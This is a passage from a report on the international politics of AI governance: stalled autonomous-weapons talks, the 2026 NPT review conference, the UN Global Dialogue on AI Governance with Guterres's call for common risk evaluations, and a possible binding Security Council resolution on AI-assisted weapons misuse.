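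Talks on subjects closer to weapons have been slower. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and Nicolini reports that more than 120 countries have signalled willingness to negotiate. In November 2026 about 100 of them pressed for talks on a binding instrument but did not get them, according to Global Issues. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that year failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

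The UN General Assembly is a broader forum than the Council, but it has no power to bind states. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026 (Arab News, *Guterres calls for ban on ‘killer robots’*, 2026). In the Council's debate on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to use the dialogue and a new scientific panel to agree on "common baselines" for the most capable AI systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. Common tests would also help a future Council mandate, because national officials could copy them when writing their laws.

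Neither route has yet produced a binding global rule on AI-assisted weapons misuse. The Council could still adopt one in a single vote before any treaty talks finish, just as it acted in 2004 before the maritime negotiations had finished. At least one permanent member would have to push for the resolution, and the two that host most of the leading developers would have to let it pass.
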